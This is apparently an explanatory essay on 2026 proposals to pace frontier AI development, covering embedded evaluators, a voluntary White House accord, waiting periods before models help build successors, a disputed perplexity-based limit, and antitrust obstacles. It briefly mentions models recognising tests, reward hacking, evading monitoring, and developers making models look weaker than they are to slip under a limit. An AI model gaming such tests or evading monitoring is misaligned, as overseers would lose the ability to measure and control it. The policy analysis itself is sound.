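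NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He welcomed the choice of evaluators but noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. But OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the pilot as only a first phase.

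The timing also limits what competitors can learn. If Apollo's four months began with the announcement, they will end in March 2027, so a rival deciding this winter whether to hold back a model may not have any of Apollo's findings. METR's presence at both companies is more promising because, even if different staff do the work, METR could ask the same questions at each company and report the answers in the same terms.

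California sued OpenAI in the week of its announcement, and Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Companies that let evaluators publish their findings can expect prosecutors to read them.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29 President Trump signed an accord with the heads or senior executives of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, although Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* records that the parties called it "morally binding". Each company promised four layers of control:

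1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and sees that the company fixes any problems

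The companies evidently made the promise about unintended hacking in response to the summer's incidents. SB 53 has no equivalent and does not require an outside audit. However, the accord is weaker than SB 53 on transparency. Auditors report to the board committee, and the companies did not promise to publish the results or a summary of them. The signatories say that the four layers will give the public confidence in the technology, but the public would have to rely on the board's account of the audits.

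Competitors are hardly better off, because the six companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices, where they can compare notes but don't have to show one another an audit. They can also choose different auditors and tests, because the accord sets no common auditor or single method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. If Google's auditor and Meta's both reported that controls were "operating as intended", they might be describing very different controls.

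In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the administration's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's text was public, but three weeks earlier advocacy groups had written to Trump asking him to release the confidential framework under which the government reviews new models (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

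### Five principles for a law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier more generally. The first two build on the framework that Anthropic proposed in June. The other three would go further, putting evaluators inside every frontier developer and letting the government slow development as well as block releases.

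Full recursive self-improvement would mean a model builds its successor with no human involvement. Amodei thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. He would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

A hypothetical example shows why the comparison is apt. Suppose a new generation of models takes 300 days to build and depends on help from the previous one. A 60-day wait then lengthens the cycle by a fifth. If automation cut the building time to 30 days, the same wait would triple the cycle to 90 days, leaving about four generations a year instead of twelve. Even if building took no time, the wait would limit developers to about six generations a year. The rule therefore slows development only slightly while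 people do most of the research, but much more as AI takes over.

It is also very hard to check from outside, because the restricted use happens inside the company. A competitor can see when Anthropic releases a model but not when Anthropic first uses it for research. This part of the law would depend on the embedded evaluators.

On other questions, Amodei leans towards stricter rules than OpenAI's June blueprint does. As Mowshowitz quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he says complying with it should not protect a company from liability for harm its carelessness causes.

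Anthropic has begun following a weaker version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on future models, except for safety work. It has also paused new frontier releases until it is better at flagging misuse, and postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

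Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. A competitor could reasonably draw the same conclusion. Securities law, though not written for AI safety, made this claim more credible than a blog post could, and the potential cost of lying to investors is much larger than California's $1 million fine.

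### A limit measured by perplexity

OpenAI's proposal, from Altman and Brockman, would set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. For the first, they would have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. OpenAI currently favours perplexity, together with other tests, as the measure.

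Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a language model learns to assign a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. For a text of *N* tokens, where the model gave the tokens that really came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*

perplexity = *e*^loss

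If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the loss would be ln 4, or about 1.39, and the perplexity would be 4. On average, the model would be as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. The two measures always rank models in the same order, so people use them almost interchangeably.

Earlier in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's figures going back to GPT-3.5. He acknowledged, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Altman linked the idea to the White House accord, under which the companies had already agreed to develop common standards.

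The curve showed that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Pretraining then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2, and improved further in an unreleased internal model. Competitors can learn about the state of the race from this, but nothing about OpenAI's safeguards. Disclosed on its own, such information could lead a rival to speed up.

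Comparing companies is harder than plotting one company's progress. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/4. One treats the word as a single token and has a perplexity of 4. The other splits it into two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 each and has a perplexity of 2, although it predicted the word no better. Measuring loss per character would solve this, but the companies would also need to use the same test text, which none of the models should have seen in training.

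### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic responded in kind on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining loss curve and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures (Kaplan, 2026). He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit.

His first objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. He compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

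| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

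Kaplan also argues that a limit on loss would be easy to game. Companies usually want their models to do well on tests, but under a limit they would want their models to look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would assign a very low probability to every Z in an ordinary text, so its perplexity would be high and it would seem far weaker than it was. They still think a concrete number is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

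The third objection is that developers who could not improve pretraining would rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what people want. Kaplan offers some evidence that heavier pretraining is safer. In Anthropic's automated tests, misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for its small Haiku 5.5 model to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But he concedes that models are getting better at recognising tests, which could explain part of the fall. Anthropic also has a stake in this question because it plans to begin pretraining a new model in January.

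How much a limit would slow progress is uncertain. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among models with public weights, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models overall. If that held for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The real effect might be smaller, because companies would put more effort into everything the limit did not cover.

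Kaplan would combine several measures:

- capability scores taken after all training
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- measurements of how much AI is speeding up research
- embedded auditors
- a waiting period before a new model helps to build its successor

This package is probably better than a perplexity limit alone, which OpenAI had never proposed. Larsen and colleagues similarly call a simple perplexity limit good but weaker than other pacing proposals. The two companies are now arguing about which measurements to use. Developers had not got this far with any earlier proposal to limit one another.

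The exchange also exposed a problem with existing law. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 53, and some with far fewer. If Kaplan counted operations as the law does, California did not require transparency reports on most of those models. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a less forthcoming developer with equally efficient methods would not have to.

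So far, each company has measured its own models, and no outsider has confirmed the figures. The embedded evaluators could confirm them. METR, which has evaluators in both companies, could test each company's models on the same secret text and tell each company whether the other had exceeded an agreed limit, without revealing by how much.

### What competitors may lawfully agree

Amodei warned in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The main obstacle in the United States is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they treat some kinds, such as agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever their benefits.

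Sharing a jailbreak or the results of a safety test is likely to get the more lenient treatment, because it helps each company improve its product and leaves it free to compete. An agreement to delay training or hold models below a limit is much riskier. A court might see it as a restriction of output, because customers would get weaker products and get them later.

The companies would reply that competition makes AI dangerous. A professional society of American engineers made a similar argument in the 1970s to defend its ban on competitive bidding, claiming that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Developers could try to distinguish their case by agreeing on safety standards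 that each company could meet in its own way, but a common ceiling on capability would be harder to defend.

The president's signature on the accord does not remove the antitrust risk. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval of the oil companies' scheme gave them no immunity, because only Congress could grant it. The accord's regular meetings could even add to the risk if the companies all slowed down afterwards and a court inferred that they had agreed to do so.

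Two routes carry less risk. First, a developer can set its own limit without any agreement with competitors, and Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that labs could adopt individually. But competitors would have little assurance that such a limit would last. Second, rivals can lobby together for a law that would restrain them all, a right that the Supreme Court recognised in 1961. If Congress imposed Amodei's waiting period, the companies would need no agreement and therefore no exemption.

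The closest model for a genuine agreement may be the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for actions under an approved agreement. The Attorney General must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve the purpose. An exemption for pacing could work the same way. It would need to cover limits on training, internal use and release, and the exchange of evidence to verify those limits, but exclude prices, customers and hiring. New developers should be able to join on equal terms. The companies would still need to comply with European competition law, which an American exemption cannot override.

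### Regulatory capture, or too little?

Critics accuse Anthropic of "regulatory capture" when it supports regulation, as Amodei acknowledged in September. They say large companies want rules that keep out smaller ones. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, made this argument against the November plan, Freedom Bunker reports. He argued that rules only companies with large legal teams can satisfy would let the incumbents write the rules and shut out everyone behind them. He also objected that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

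The complaint about officials is fair, particularly when the government's existing reviews are secret. The charge of capture fits some of the proposals better than others. A waiting period hurts the leader most, since followers can use the time to catch up, and Anthropic would give up part of its lead. Audits and evaluators impose fixed costs, which a large company can bear more easily. A capability limit negotiated by a few companies deserves the most suspicion, because they could set it just above their own best models and stop anyone else from overtaking them. Public terms and a regulator's approval would reduce that risk.

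Other critics think the plans demand too little. Mowshowitz supports audited risk reports and outside testing but sees nothing yet that would enforce them. He doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote one policy to satisfy SB 53 and treats another as its real one. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant developer joined it. Amodei has said only that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

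Not every competitor has slowed down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. One of its managers had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Google may have had adequate safeguards for each release, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a reliable way to check.

Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown, telling the industry that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. In China, the state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies". The charge has some basis, since Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips while asking China to cooperate on safety. The two governments have agreed on an incident reporting hotline, which Amodei welcomed. Either government could use it to warn the other about a dangerous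 model, but Chinese developers have no evaluators inside Anthropic or OpenAI, and the American companies have none in China.
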